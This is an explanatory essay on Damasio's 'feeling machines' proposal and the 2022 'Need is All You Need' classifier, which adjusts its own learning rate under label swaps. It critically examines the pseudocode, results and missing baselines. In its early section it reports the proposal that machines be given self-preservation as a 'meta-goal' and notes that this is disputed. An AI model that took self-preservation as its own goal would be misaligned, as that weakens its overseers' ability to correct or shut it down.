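# Homeostatic neural networks and the "Need is all you need" experiments on concept shift

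## The proposal for feeling machines, 2019 to 2020

A homeostatic neural network is an artificial neural network that regulates part of its own internal condition, roughly as an animal regulates its temperature or blood sugar. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes an image classifier of this kind. The objects it classifies change how fast it learns, so its ability to learn comes to depend on classifying them well. When the correct labels kept changing, it adapted better than a network with a fixed learning speed. Antonio Damasio is a Portuguese neuroscientist who directs the Brain and Creativity Institute at the University of Southern California. Kingson Man is a neuroscientist who has long worked with him, and Hartmut Neven is a researcher at Google. They posted the paper in May 2022 and revised it in December 2024.

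In 2019 Man and Damasio proposed that machines with something at stake in their own condition would behave more intelligently, and might develop an equivalent of feeling to guide them. They called these feeling machines. The 2022 classifier was the first experimental test of the proposal, but it could test only part of it, and which part depends on what Damasio means by a feeling.

### Homeostasis and feeling

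Homeostasis is the regulation of a body's internal states, such as temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake, within the range in which it can survive. It does not require a brain. Damasio said in a Nautilus interview, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), that bacteria regulate themselves "without having a self".

Damasio holds that feeling arrived with nervous systems, which let animals represent the state of their bodies as well as regulate it. In his account, feelings are the mental expression of that state. The basic ones, which he calls homeostatic feelings, include hunger, thirst, pain, malaise and well-being. According to Closer to Truth's summary of the theory, *Damasio’s Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness*, they continuously represent how close the body is to its ideal state. The signals travel from the viscera and muscles through the nerves and spinal cord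 to the brainstem. Because the nervous system is inside the body it represents, the two can act on each other directly, unlike an eye and the tree it sees.

Damasio's own example is suffocation. The brainstem detects a lack of oxygen and agitates the person, which makes them more likely to find air. A reflex could do some of this, but Damasio thinks the feeling also makes the person aware that something is wrong, so they can act deliberately, for example by opening a window instead of only breathing harder. In a lecture covered in *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?*, a news report from the Moscow university HSE, he also separated feelings from emotions, treating emotions as actions and feelings as experiences. A robot that recoils from a flame might then have something like an emotion, but whether it felt anything would remain open.

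He also argues that consciousness itself arises from homeostatic feelings. His main evidence is that the patients he has studied with a complete loss of consciousness all had brainstem damage, whereas large lesions of the cerebral cortex impaired consciousness without abolishing it in the same way. This is suggestive, but the brainstem might only keep the rest of the brain running, as a power supply does for a computer, while consciousness arises elsewhere. Other theorists think sophisticated information processing is enough for consciousness, even without a body.

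Even if Damasio is right, self-regulation alone does not produce feeling, as the example of bacteria shows. Some part of the system also has to represent how the regulation is going.

### Whose goals?

Man and Damasio took the idea to AI researchers in March 2019, at a Stanford symposium on conscious AI systems. The meeting's page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *AAAI Spring Symposium 2019*, lists their "Homeostatically Motivated Intelligence for Feeling Machines" among the short and position papers. They published the longer argument later that year in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

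In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from the common view that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. They object that this leaves open the crucial question of whose goals they are. A chess program pursues checkmate because programmers gave it that target, and nothing happens to the program if it loses. An organism, by contrast, has to stay alive, and other things are good or bad for it largely depending on how they affect its survival. Man and Damasio call self-preservation a "meta-goal" and argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have it too.

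The argument seems to be that self-preservation would make a machine more capable because it gives the machine some way of evaluating any situation, while a list of goals covers only the situations its designer foresaw. Jung (2024) explains this in *Are Religious Machines Possible?*, a study in religion and science that follows the 2019 paper closely. A machine with the objective of preserving itself can sort whatever it meets into rewards and losses, and its behaviour can become more complex as its surroundings do. Jung quotes Man and Damasio's phrase that such a robot would become "its own locus of concern".

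That argument is about motivation, and it would hold even for a machine with no inner life. Feeling requires more, so Man and Damasio turn to soft robotics, the building of robots from flexible materials. A soft skin with sensors in it can register pressure, stretch and temperature at many points, and some of the materials they cite can locate damage or heal themselves. A robot with such a body can detect when it is slightly damaged, or damaged in one place. They also propose multisensory abstraction, which merges data from several senses into one common representation. Presumably the merged data would include the state of the body, so that the sight of a flame and the damage it does would be part of the same representation.

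They write, in a passage that Jung quotes, that soft matter is "not sufficient to generate feeling on its own" but is more likely to create the kind of relationship that allows an approximation to feeling. They also grant that the biochemistry of living tissue may be essential for experience like ours.

The question "whose goals?" still applies to a robot designed to preserve itself, because its engineers gave it that goal. Di Paolo and Iizuka had already made this point in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (2007), where they wrote that the goals of an externally designed robot are "extrinsic to it", however adaptive or lifelike its performance. In their view, a system has its own goals only if it keeps producing and sustaining itself in conditions where its parts, left alone, would run down. A living cell does this through its metabolism.

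One could answer on Man and Damasio's behalf that no organism chose to value its survival either, since evolution saw to that. I doubt this would move Di Paolo and Iizuka, whose concern is less with who started the process than with whether the system now carries it on. But their position does leave a way in. They think designers could set up the right materials and organisation and then let an autonomous system form itself, and on that view a body that repairs itself would count for more than a survival goal written in code. (Whether anyone should build machines that act to survive is a separate quarrel, and readers of the 2019 paper started it at once.)

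Man and Damasio made three predictions about the machines they had in mind:

- they would exhibit equivalents to feeling;
- they would function better across a range of environments;
- they would serve as a platform for investigating consciousness, intelligence and feeling itself.

An experiment on a classifier can test only the prediction about functioning better, because accuracy is easy to measure and the experimenter can vary the environment. Accuracy is not evidence of equivalents to feeling, since a network could score well with or without them, and researchers would need to agree on a sign of their presence before looking for them. Being a platform for research is a use people may make of a machine, so no single result could refute it. Di Paolo and Iizuka's warning about models also applies here. A model of something need not be an instance of it, so researchers could learn a good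 deal about need from a simulated network even if the network itself has no needs.

### Learning rate and concept shift

To see what "functioning better" could mean for a classifier, it helps to know how one learns. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes: a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, to one of the ten classes from 0 to 9. A neural network does this by passing the picture through layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between units, the weights, determine the answer. In training, the network produces an answer, and a formula called the loss measures how far that answer is from the correct label. The training program then works out, for every weight, in which direction and how steeply the loss would change if that weight changed. This is the gradient. Finally the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers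 the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The procedure is gradient descent, and η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in response to each error. If the gradient for some weight is 2, a learning rate of 0.1 moves that weight by 0.2, and a rate of 0.001 moves it by 0.002. The network hardly learns if the rate is very low, but if it is very high, the network overshoots and each new example tends to wipe out what it learned from earlier ones. Engineers usually choose the rate in advance or set a rule for changing it during training.

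All this assumes that the lessons stay true. Write x for an input and y for its label. P(x) is then the probability of meeting a given input, and P(y|x) the probability that a given label is the right one for that input. Concept shift is the case in which

P_train(y|x) ≠ P_test(y|x), while P(x) stays the same.

In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the labels that go with them change. *Need is All You Need* gives the example of online advertising in a pandemic. The same person, with the same age and browsing history, may have clicked on adverts for flights in January 2020 and ignored them in April. A system that had learned to predict clicks before the pandemic would keep showing that person adverts for flights.

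A shift of this kind is hard to detect because it shows up only in the network's errors, not in the inputs. It also calls for different learning rates at different times. Just after a shift, the old weights are misleading, and a high rate helps to replace them. Between shifts, a high rate does harm because the network keeps overreacting to odd examples. No single fixed rate suits both conditions, so a network that adjusts its own rate could do better. This does not show that the network needs a stake in the outcome, since a good rule for adjusting the rate might be enough.

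### Ashby's homeostat and Di Paolo's robots

The idea that a machine might adapt by keeping its internal state steady goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician. In the late 1940s he built a device he named the homeostat, which consisted of four electromagnetic units that he could connect in different ways. "Homeostat" now also means any system that regulates its own internal state, including the 2022 network.

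*A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006), a set of lecture notes, explains the theory behind the homeostat. An organism has what Ashby called essential variables, quantities closely tied to survival, and behaviour is adaptive if it helps to keep them within viable limits. This involves two feedback loops. One runs continuously between the organism and its surroundings. The other acts only when an essential variable leaves its limits, and it changes the settings that govern the organism's behaviour. In the homeostat, these changes were random and continued until the machine reached settings that kept its essential variables within their limits. Ashby called this ultrastability. The device had no representation of a goal and no information about which settings were better.

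Ezequiel Di Paolo put the same principle into a neural network. In Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), simulated robots steer towards a series of lights. Each neuron in a robot's network has a permitted range of activity, and its connections can change when its activity leaves that range. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots for reaching the lights and keeping their neurons within range, but not for coping with any disruption. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right halves of their vision. The robots lost the ability to approach light, which in most cases pushed neurons out of range and triggered changes in the connections. After a long time, they began approaching lights again. They also eventually adapted to drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

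The inversion is similar to concept shift. The lights are unchanged, but a signal that used to call for a left turn now calls for a right turn, so the robot has to replace its old response with the opposite one. By 2000, then, there was already some evidence, though thin, that internal regulation can help a network adapt to this sort of change. Di Paolo described the results as preliminary and the model as raising unsolved questions. One question is why a return to internal balance should also restore light-seeking, since the neurons gain nothing from light. A robot could in principle reach perfect balance while sitting still in the dark. The most likely reason this did not happen is that evolution had selected for balance and light-seeking together.

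Man and Damasio cite both Ashby and Di Paolo. *Need is All You Need* criticizes earlier systems for taking an "outside-in" approach, in which designers told a machine to hold "arbitrary values" within a range. Plenty of everyday devices do this. Phones switch to power saving when the battery runs low, as a reader of the blog SelfAwarePatterns remarked in a discussion of the 2019 paper, and processors slow down when they overheat. Robots with a more lifelike version also already existed. Jung describes the "cyber rodents" of Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe, which had to find battery packs. They foraged in routine patterns when their energy was high and tried new patterns when it was low.

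The systems in these cases lack vulnerability, in the sense that a bad internal state reduces a system's ability to correct that state. A starving animal is vulnerable because it moves slowly and thinks badly, which makes it worse at finding food. A phone could calculate as well at ten per cent charge as at ninety if its designers had not programmed it to save power. Damasio made much the same observation in Nautilus, writing that as long as a computer has electricity, it goes on "operating always the same way".

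Ashby's homeostat lacks it as well, since the machine could stay outside its limits indefinitely without harm. In his lecture notes, Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without causing death, and in what sense it is essential if it can. The complaint applies less clearly to his own robots, because the variable that goes out of range is the activity of the neurons that steer them. But going out of range makes those neurons more open to change, which helps the robot, whereas starvation harms an animal.

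Man, Damasio and Neven first described their network, which they designed to be vulnerable in this sense, in "Truth or Consequences", a two-page sketch in the proceedings of the 2020 Conference on Artificial Life (*ALIFE 2020*, edited by Bongard, Lovato and colleagues, 2020). The vulnerable part of the network that followed two years later is its learning rate, which the pictures it classifies can harm. The network has no soft skin or body of any kind.

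## How the 2022 network regulates its own learning rate

Apart from how its learning rate changes, the network in *Need is All You Need* is an ordinary small classifier, and many others would have worked as well. It takes the 784 brightness values of a 28-by-28-pixel image and passes them through two hidden layers, of 80 and 60 units, to ten output units, one for each class. The hidden units use the standard ELU function, which leaves positive totals unchanged and compresses negative ones towards a lower limit. The network has about 68,000 weights, which start at random values scaled according to the number of inputs to each unit.

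Man, Damasio and Neven used two public image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Fashion-MNIST, which its makers meant as a harder substitute, contains images of the same size showing ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags.

### Digits with side effects

The class of an object also determines how it can affect the network's learning rate. The digits 0 to 4 are inhibitory and lower the rate, while the digits 5 to 9 are excitatory and raise it. *Need is All You Need* compares the network to a drinker who has to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer and needs a drink every so often to stay suitably alert.

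The assignment is arbitrary, since nothing about the shape of a 7 makes it excitatory. Fashion-MNIST also numbers its classes from 0 to 9, so the same rule would make trousers inhibitory and ankle boots excitatory. The effect belongs to the label rather than the picture, so the label swaps in the experiments can change a picture's effect. When "zero" and "nine" exchange labels, pictures of a 0 change from inhibitory to excitatory. Swapping "zero" and "three" changes the right answer for both kinds of picture but not their effects, because both labels are inhibitory. Of the 45 possible pairs of classes, 25 pair an inhibitory class with an excitatory one, so a random swap inverts the effects a little more than half the time.

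The network can "ingest" an object, which means accepting the change in learning rate, or reject it and keep its current rate. This single rate applies to every weight. The paper mentions a more selective method, published by Kirkpatrick and colleagues in 2017, that slows learning only in the neurons that mattered for earlier tasks, so the others can still learn new ones. Something similar would be useful after a swap, when eight of the ten classes are unchanged. With the homeostat's single rate, an increase helps the network relearn the two swapped classes but also makes the other eight easier to disturb.

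### One decision, step by step

The pseudocode in *Need is All You Need*, an outline of the program in half-formal language, works as follows.

1. The network classifies one picture at a time. After each picture it receives the correct label and adjusts its weights by gradient descent at its current learning rate. The program keeps the last 100 pictures and their labels in a memory.
2. Every 100 steps, the program considers a change of learning rate. The network's answer for the current picture sets the direction: down for 0 to 4, up for 5 to 9.
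3. The program makes two copies of the network. One trains once through the memory at the proposed rate, and the other does the same at the current rate.
4. The program counts how many of the 100 pictures in the memory each copy now classifies correctly.
5. If the copy with the proposed rate gets strictly more of them right, the real network adopts that rate. Otherwise it keeps the old one. Either way, the program discards both copies and the real network carries on with its own weights.

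The numbers in this example are invented, except for 0.005, the network's starting learning rate in the experiments. Suppose the step is 0.0005 and the network classifies the current picture as "seven". Seven is excitatory, so the proposed rate is 0.0055. The copy that trains at 0.0055 gets 93 of the 100 pictures right, and the copy that trains at 0.005 gets 91. The network therefore ingests the seven and learns at 0.0055 for at least the next 100 pictures. If both copies had scored 93, it would have rejected the seven. If it had classified the picture as "two", the proposed rate would have been 0.0045, and the program would not have tried 0.0055.

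Man, Damasio and Neven liken this to answering the question "How does this object make me feel?" This description is loose because the network's only input is the picture. It has no information about its own learning rate, and the program around it makes the comparison.

Some details of the procedure probably affect which rates the network settles on. Ties must be common, because the scores are whole numbers and a small change in the rate will often leave all 100 answers unchanged, especially once the network gets nearly everything right. The network always keeps its present rate in a tie, so its rate will tend to stay the same when it is doing well. The copies are also tested on the pictures they have just trained on. A higher rate moves a copy further towards the answers for those pictures, which may bias the decisions towards higher rates.

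The memory can also be out of date. In the harshest condition of the experiments, two classes swap labels every 100 pictures. If a swap happened halfway through the 100 stored pictures, about a fifth of the 50 older ones, or ten pictures, would have the wrong label by the time of the decision, and a copy would gain points for giving the old answers.

Simulating the two copies triples the number of training updates. Each copy makes 100 updates for every 100 real ones, and all 200 are then discarded. Scoring the copies takes another 200 classifications. An epoch, which is one pass through the training pictures, has 50,000 steps in these experiments, so it involves 500 decisions and 100,000 discarded updates. The extra computation hardly matters for a network this small, but for a large model it would be a lot of computation for choosing one number.

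### When the network misreads a digit

The claim that this network has a need rests largely on the idea that its mistakes harm it. According to *Need is All You Need*, misidentifying an object can lead to "mis-prediction of the object's effects on the learner". For example, someone who mistakes beer for coffee expects to wake up but gets drowsy. Man, Damasio and Neven use Douglas Hofstadter's phrase "strange loop" to describe the network's feedback. Accurate classification leads to good decisions about the learning rate, which lead to more accurate classification, so accuracy becomes desirable to the classifier itself.

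In the printed pseudocode, however, a misreading cannot cause this kind of misprediction, because the correct label never alters the effect. The network's answer sets the direction of the proposed change, the copies test that change, and the real network then receives either the same change or none.

Suppose the picture shows a seven, but the network classifies it as a two. The program compares a learning rate of 0.0045 with 0.005, and the lower rate scores better. According to the paper's text, the network should then accept the object because it predicts a lower rate, but its rate should rise to 0.0055 because the object is really a seven. In the pseudocode, the rate falls to 0.0045, as in the simulation, because the change depends on the network's classification rather than the actual digit.

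A misreading therefore changes only whether the network is offered an increase or a decrease in its learning rate, which is hardly a penalty. If the network would do better at a lower rate, misreading a seven as a two helps it. Confusion does not make the offers worse on average either, because the digits divide about evenly between the two groups. A network that guesses at random receives roughly as many upward and downward offers as one that reads every digit correctly, and choosing the direction at random would work about as well. The exception is a network whose errors all favor one direction. If it answered "zero" to everything, every offer would be a reduction and it could never raise its rate.

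A small change would make the pseudocode match the text. The program could simulate the effect of the predicted label and then apply the effect of the correct one. Mistakes would then do harm, especially just after a swap between the two groups, when the network still classifies the oval as "zero" and the program still treats it as inhibitory. The experiments ran on MATLAB code, which the paper assigns to an appendix. That code may well differ from the pseudocode, so the objection may not apply to it. But one version of the abstract of *Need is All You Need* fits the pseudocode better than the paper's own text does. In that version, the learning rate changes "as a direct result of perceiving and classifying the digits", which suggests that the network's classification of the digit produces the effect.

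### Need and vulnerability

Even with that repair, it would be hard to say what the network needs, because a need ordinarily gets worse if neglected. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), which cites Man and Damasio, describes an agent that has to eat and sleep and that uses energy when it acts, so it cannot go without food forever.

The 2022 network can reject every object without deteriorating, because its learning rate does not drift by itself. The rate would stay at 0.005 indefinitely, as in a conventional network with a fixed rate. Such a network did slightly better than the homeostat when the labels stayed the same, so rejecting everything would at worst forgo the benefits of adjusting the rate. Man, Damasio and Neven write that the learner "depends on the objects that it classifies for its continued integrity and functionality".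 It needs them for training, as any classifier does, but it does not deteriorate without their effects on its learning rate.

The case for vulnerability is stronger, because a bad learning rate can make itself harder to correct. A rate that is far too high can change the weights so much that the network answers almost at random. Both copies start from those damaged weights, so both may score around 10 out of 100, which gives little indication of which rate is better. A rate near zero can also persist, because neither copy's weights change much in 100 updates and the two will probably tie, leaving the rate as it was.

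The network seems much less vulnerable at moderate rates. The program stores the memory, has the correct labels and compares the scores, and a poor learning rate doesn't impair its ability to do any of this. A network that performs poorly may even produce clearer comparisons than a good one, because its copies' scores can differ more.

The simulation also protects the network from most bad choices, since it accepts a change only after that change has improved a copy's score on recent pictures. Animals can't test their choices on a copy of themselves. But a learning rate that worked well on the last 100 pictures may work badly on the next 100, particularly if the labels change again. A bad rate then affects every update until the program tests and accepts a better one. The network is therefore exposed to some consequences of its own decisions, but in the pseudocode the danger comes mainly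 from changes in the labels and hardly at all from misreading a digit.

### Homeostasis without a set point

The human body keeps its temperature near a set point of about 37 °C, and a person dies if it strays too far. The pseudocode has no such set point for the learning rate, and nothing in it corresponds to death.

A fixed target for the learning rate would not work well, because the best rate depends on how often the labels change. Bodies also change their targets. For example, heart rate can rise before a race in anticipation of the effort, a kind of regulation that physiologists call allostasis. The network's changing learning rate is closer to this than to a steady body temperature, although the program responds to the recent past rather than anticipating changes. But the rise in heart rate helps to keep other quantities, such as the brain's oxygen supply, within the limits the animal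 needs to survive. The learning rate helps to maintain only a score on the last 100 pictures, and the network continues to exist however low that score falls.

The network is described as having only "some homeostatic features" in the abstract of *Need is All You Need* in the NeurIPS conference listing. That is easier to defend, since the network regulates an internal quantity that affects how well it works.

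Man, Damasio and Neven had complained that earlier designers told their systems to regulate arbitrary values. A critic could make the same complaint about their own program, because they decided which digits raise the learning rate and told it to keep whichever rate classifies better. They answer that the learning rate is not arbitrary, because it controls the network's "ongoing ability to make good decisions", and those decisions affect the rate in turn.

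The network differs from a thermostat, whose ability to switch the heating on does not depend on the temperature of the room. Its learning rate affects how every later error changes the weights, and the copies in the next decision start from those weights. The network differs less from Di Paolo's robots, in which the neurons that had to stay within range also steered the robot. The designers still choose the network's goal. If someone replaced accuracy in the program with another score, perhaps one that favoured slow learning, the network would regulate itself towards that score, even if it classified worse as a result.

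"Need is all you need" distinguishes its design from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The paper argues that its network does not maximize an arbitrary reward and that the object of the game is "simply to keep playing". The two methods do differ, but the difference does not make the network's need more convincing. A reinforcement learner might learn, for example, that sevens are worth accepting when the labels change quickly. The 2022 network never learns how any object affects its learning rate or when to accept one, because the designers specified the effects and the program calculates each decision afresh.

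An engineer could describe the whole procedure as hill climbing, which means trying a small change and keeping it if the score improves. The experimenters decide how many epochs the run lasts, and nothing the network does can end it, so "keep playing" does not describe the pseudocode well.

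## What the concept-shift experiments found and left untested

Man, Damasio and Neven tested the self-regulating network against two other learners. All three started with a learning rate of 0.005. One comparison learner kept that rate throughout, while the other's rate drifted at random, to check whether any change in the rate would help. The self-regulating network changed its rate only when a simulated copy scored strictly better with the new rate. The experiments ranged from 0 to 500 label swaps per epoch, with 20 replicates so that the results did not depend on a single set of starting weights.

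### How hard 500 swaps are

An epoch has 50,000 images, so 500 swaps per epoch means one swap every 100 images, and 10 swaps per epoch means one every 5,000. Each swap exchanges the labels of two of the ten classes, so a classifier that had been perfect would fall to about 80 per cent accuracy.

The damage accumulates if the network does not relearn. A second swap usually affects two more classes, though it may involve one that has already moved, and one time in 45 it simply reverses the first. On average, a perfect classifier that stopped learning would still be right about this fraction of pictures after *k* swaps:

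0.1 + 0.9 × (7/9)^k

| Swaps missed | Average accuracy | Images elapsed at 10 swaps per epoch | Images elapsed at 500 swaps per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 64% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 36% | 25,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 17% | 50,000 | 1,000 |

Random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. At the highest rate of shift, a classifier that stopped learning would fall close to that after 1,000 images, a fiftieth of an epoch.

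The network also has few examples to relearn from. With a swap every 100 images, it sees about 20 images from the two swapped classes before the next swap, compared with about 1,000 at 10 swaps per epoch. In principle, a learner with a built-in rule that labels always swap in pairs could work out the whole swap from its first mistake and stay near 99 per cent accuracy. Gradient descent doesn't use this rule, so it has to move the weights away from the old answer one image at a time.

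### Results at a steady rate of shift

When the labels never changed, the network with a constant learning rate did best and the homeostat was only marginally worse. This remained true up to about 10 label swaps per epoch. At 500 swaps, the constant-rate network fell to near chance, while the homeostat kept improving. *Need is All You Need* presents these results mostly as curves and gives few exact accuracies, but the difference at 500 swaps is clear without them.

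The constant-rate network probably failed because its learning rate of 0.005 was too low. If 20 lessons at that rate are not enough to replace an old answer, the network is still unlearning one swap when the next arrives, and it gradually moves down the rows of the table above. Eventually it has learned something like an average of many contradictory labellings, and its answers are little better than guesses.

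The homeostat's learning rate settled at a level that depended on the amount of shift, even though the program had no information about how often the labels would change. This is evidence that the regulation works. Engineers often spend a lot of time looking for a good learning rate, so a network that finds one itself is useful.

Once its learning rate has settled, the homeostat is more or less a constant-rate network with a different constant. The comparison at 500 swaps may therefore have been mainly between a suitable rate and an unsuitable one. The rate of 0.005 evidently suited stable labels, because the network that kept it did better there, but that network then used the same rate in conditions nobody had chosen it for.

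### Stormy and calm seasons

Man, Damasio and Neven also varied the rate of concept shift within a run, alternating periods of low and high shift. They call this "second-order shift". These "seasonal" runs should favour a self-regulating network most, since no fixed learning rate suits both conditions.

The homeostat's rate rose in the stormy periods, as one would hope. In the calm periods it stayed high.

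The strict acceptance test probably explains this. Suppose the labels have been stable for a while and the copy that trains at the current rate gets 99 of the 100 stored pictures right. A copy with a lower rate can win only by getting all 100. If the current rate already scores 100, no lower rate can win, so the program rejects every inhibitory object, even if a slower rate would help over the next few thousand images. Scores are lower in a storm, so a copy with a better rate has room to score higher. The rate is therefore harder to lower when the network is doing well than to raise when it is doing badly.

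A small change to the program would test this explanation. If the program broke ties in favor of the lower rate, or scored the copies on pictures they had not just trained on, the rate should fall in calm periods. If it stayed high, something else would be responsible.

A learning rate that stays high after a period of rapid concept shift leaves the network ready for the next one, but it provides only part of the expected benefit of self-regulation. Over several periods of shift and calm, a network that learns a high rate once and keeps it may do no better than one given that rate at the start by an engineer.

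### The missing controls

The experiments lack an obvious baseline, a constant learning rate tuned separately for each level of shift. At 500 swaps per epoch, for example, an experimenter would try perhaps a dozen constants and use the best one for comparison. A later experiment on a similar problem suggests how much this could matter. *Learning to Forget* (2026) studied weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every step so that it gradually loses what it learned earlier. A network with two hidden layers classified images from EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, while the experimenters reshuffled all the labels every 2,500 steps. With a fixed decay on the output layer, average accuracy ranged from 53 to 80 per cent depending on the value they chose. Weight decay is not the learning rate, but both affect how quickly a network replaces old answers, and almost any method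 could look good if compared only with the worst of those decay values.

The experiments did not compare the homeostat with a tuned constant learning rate, so they don't show whether it came close to matching one. Coming close would already be a good result, because the homeostat has to find its rate during the run, while the constant is chosen after seeing how different rates performed.

The learners also differ in how much computation they use. The homeostat computes updates that it then discards, and a fair baseline could use that computation to train on the last 100 pictures two more times. When the steps are small, three passes at a learning rate of 0.005 move the weights about as far as one pass at 0.015, so this baseline would relearn faster without any regulation. It might also do worse just after a swap, when some of the stored labels are out of date. The comparison is worth running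 because its outcome is hard to predict.

Neither of these controls would isolate the contribution of need. Another control could do so by keeping the memory, the copies and the strict test, but letting a coin toss, instead of the network's classification, decide whether the program tries a higher or a lower rate. If the coin-toss network did as well, the benefit would come from trying changes and keeping the good ones, and the supposed relation between the network and the objects it classifies would add nothing. If it did clearly worse, that would be the first direct evidence that classifying the digits correctly helps the network regulate itself.

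The learner with a randomly wandering rate in the 2022 experiments is similar to this control but can't replace it, because it lacks both the homeostat's classification and its acceptance test. Any advantage the homeostat has over it could come from either, though judging by the published pseudocode, the acceptance test is much more likely to be the source.

### Two easy datasets and one kind of change

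Man, Damasio and Neven acknowledge several limits. They used two simple datasets, showed the network the same images repeatedly, and did not compare it with Adam, a standard training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

The experiments reused images, so the network could be shown the same drawing of a 7 many times under different labels. It never had to learn unfamiliar handwriting while the labels were changing, whereas a changing environment normally brings new cases along with new rules.

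*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) includes harder versions of the test. They use the same basic kind of shift, with unchanged images and permuted labels, but on pictures of everyday objects from DomainNet and a version of CIFAR. The shift also has an intensity setting, α, which is the probability that an example receives its new label instead of its old one, so the change can be sudden or gradual. Halfway through a gradual change, each picture is equally likely to carry its old label or its new one. This could hurt a network that raises its learning rate whenever it does badly, because a fast learner would adjust to each contradictory label in turn, while a slow one would at least learn that both were common.

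The same work also used a medical dataset, Camelyon17, which has only two classes, tumour and non-tumour, so swapping them would be meaningless. The experimenters instead flipped labels on a fixed subset of image patches that the original model had classified with low confidence. Real changes in meaning often look more like this, with disputed cases changing category while clear ones stay the same.

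The 2022 experiments also varied the frequency of swaps but not their size, since every swap altered two classes out of ten. Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, trained a network alternately on two sets of yes-or-no labels and found that the system reduces to two controls, one of which is how far the two tasks disagree. This suggests that swap size should be tested separately. Five hundred small changes per epoch and fifty large ones could produce the same number of wrong labels but require different learning rates.

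Leaving Adam out of a first experiment can be justified. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradients, so it already changes how far the weights move. In a network that used both Adam and the homeostat, it would be hard to tell which effects came from the homeostat. Adam also might not have performed better than the homeostatic network. *MetaOptimize* (2024) describes it as prone to weak performance when a network has to keep learning new things, and *Adapt or Forget* (2026) sets out provable tradeoffs between Adam and ordinary gradient descent on problems that change. But even a simple first experiment could have tested Adam as a separate baseline, and other methods designed for changing problems would have been more demanding baselines.

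### Adapting the learning rate without a need

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published one of these methods, Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), in 1992, thirty years before the homeostat. IDBD gives each weight its own learning rate and adjusts the rates during learning. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) describes it as learning on two levels. The lower level changes the weights and the upper level changes the learning rates, both to reduce the same loss.

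Sutton worked it out for a simple linear predictor, which multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Write δ for the error, the correct value minus the predicted one. Each step then does the following:

β_i ← β_i + θ × δ × x_i × h_i

α_i = e^(β_i)

w_i ← w_i + α_i × δ × x_i

Here α_i is the learning rate for weight i, and θ is a small constant that sets how fast the learning rates change. The method stores the logarithm of the rate, β_i, so the rate can never become negative. h_i is a fading record of recent changes to the weight.

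In the first line, the product δ × x_i gives the direction in which the current error would move the weight. If h_i has the same sign, recent changes went in that direction but not far enough, so the learning rate rises. If the signs differ, the weight has been overshooting, so the rate falls.

The homeostat's program does much the same, checking whether a different rate would have reduced the errors, but only at intervals and for the network as a whole. IDBD estimates this at every step, for every weight, from numbers it already has. *Learning to Accelerate by the Methods of Step-size Planning* (2022) places this idea within a larger family of "meta-gradient" methods, which use gradients to adjust the settings of a learning process as well as its weights. None of these methods requires the objects to have good or bad effects on the learner.

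Separate rates help with the kind of change that Man, Damasio and Neven studied. In one test in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, some of the correct weights kept flipping while others stayed constant. IDBD lowered the rates for the constant weights and kept the rates high for those that flipped. In another test, IDBD had to track a single changing quantity through noise, and its rate followed the best possible one. It beat ordinary gradient descent and Adam on both tests. A label swap similarly changes some of the correct weights and not others, but the homeostat has a single rate, so it can't adjust the two groups separately.

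These were small linear problems, which suit IDBD, so the results don't show that it would beat the homeostat on images. Extending IDBD to networks with hidden layers takes further work, and according to *MetaOptimize*, the earlier extensions neglected some effects of the changing learning rates. For permuted labels, a simpler remedy may be to use a high learning rate in the output layer and a low one elsewhere. *Learning to Forget* points out that the features a network has learned, such as the strokes that make up a 7, remain useful after the labels change, and only the connection from features to classes has to be relearned. Setting the rates this way might therefore do much of what the homeostat does, with less damage to what the network has already learned.

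The recent experiment closest to the 2022 one includes the control that Man, Damasio and Neven left out. *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (2026) tests a network that tracks the uncertainty of each of its estimates. New evidence changes an estimate more when its uncertainty is higher, so the uncertainty acts as an adjustable learning rate. The experimenters kept the labels of classes 0 to 4 fixed and reshuffled those of classes 5 to 9 every 64 iterations, with 120 training images per iteration. They gave each method the learning rate that had worked best for it in hindsight.

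The network still had a lower error than its rivals throughout and recovered faster after each reshuffle. These results are averages over about 47 reshuffles and three random starts. They are better evidence for adaptation than beating an untuned constant, although the changes were much less frequent. A reshuffle of five labels moves four of them on average, as many as two swaps do. With one reshuffle every 7,680 images, that is about 13 swaps per 50,000 images, close to the rate at which the 2022 homeostat still had no advantage.

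Adaptive methods can work without need, but need could still be a good way to build one, or could matter for reasons other than accuracy. One possible reason is that learning uses an animal's resources. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (Njaradi, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues, 2026) treats the learning rate as something an agent has to regulate for this reason, weighing better performance against the effort of learning. In the homeostat, a high learning rate does harm only by causing later mistakes. If fast learning also used up something the network had to replace, lowering the rate between concept shifts would help the network even when its score was perfect.

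### The 2024 revision

The December 2024 revision of the preprint added three kilobytes to a file of more than 6,600 kilobytes, which suggests it contains no substantial new experiments. *Need is All You Need* also appeared in the programme of NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, with a shorter and more cautious abstract.

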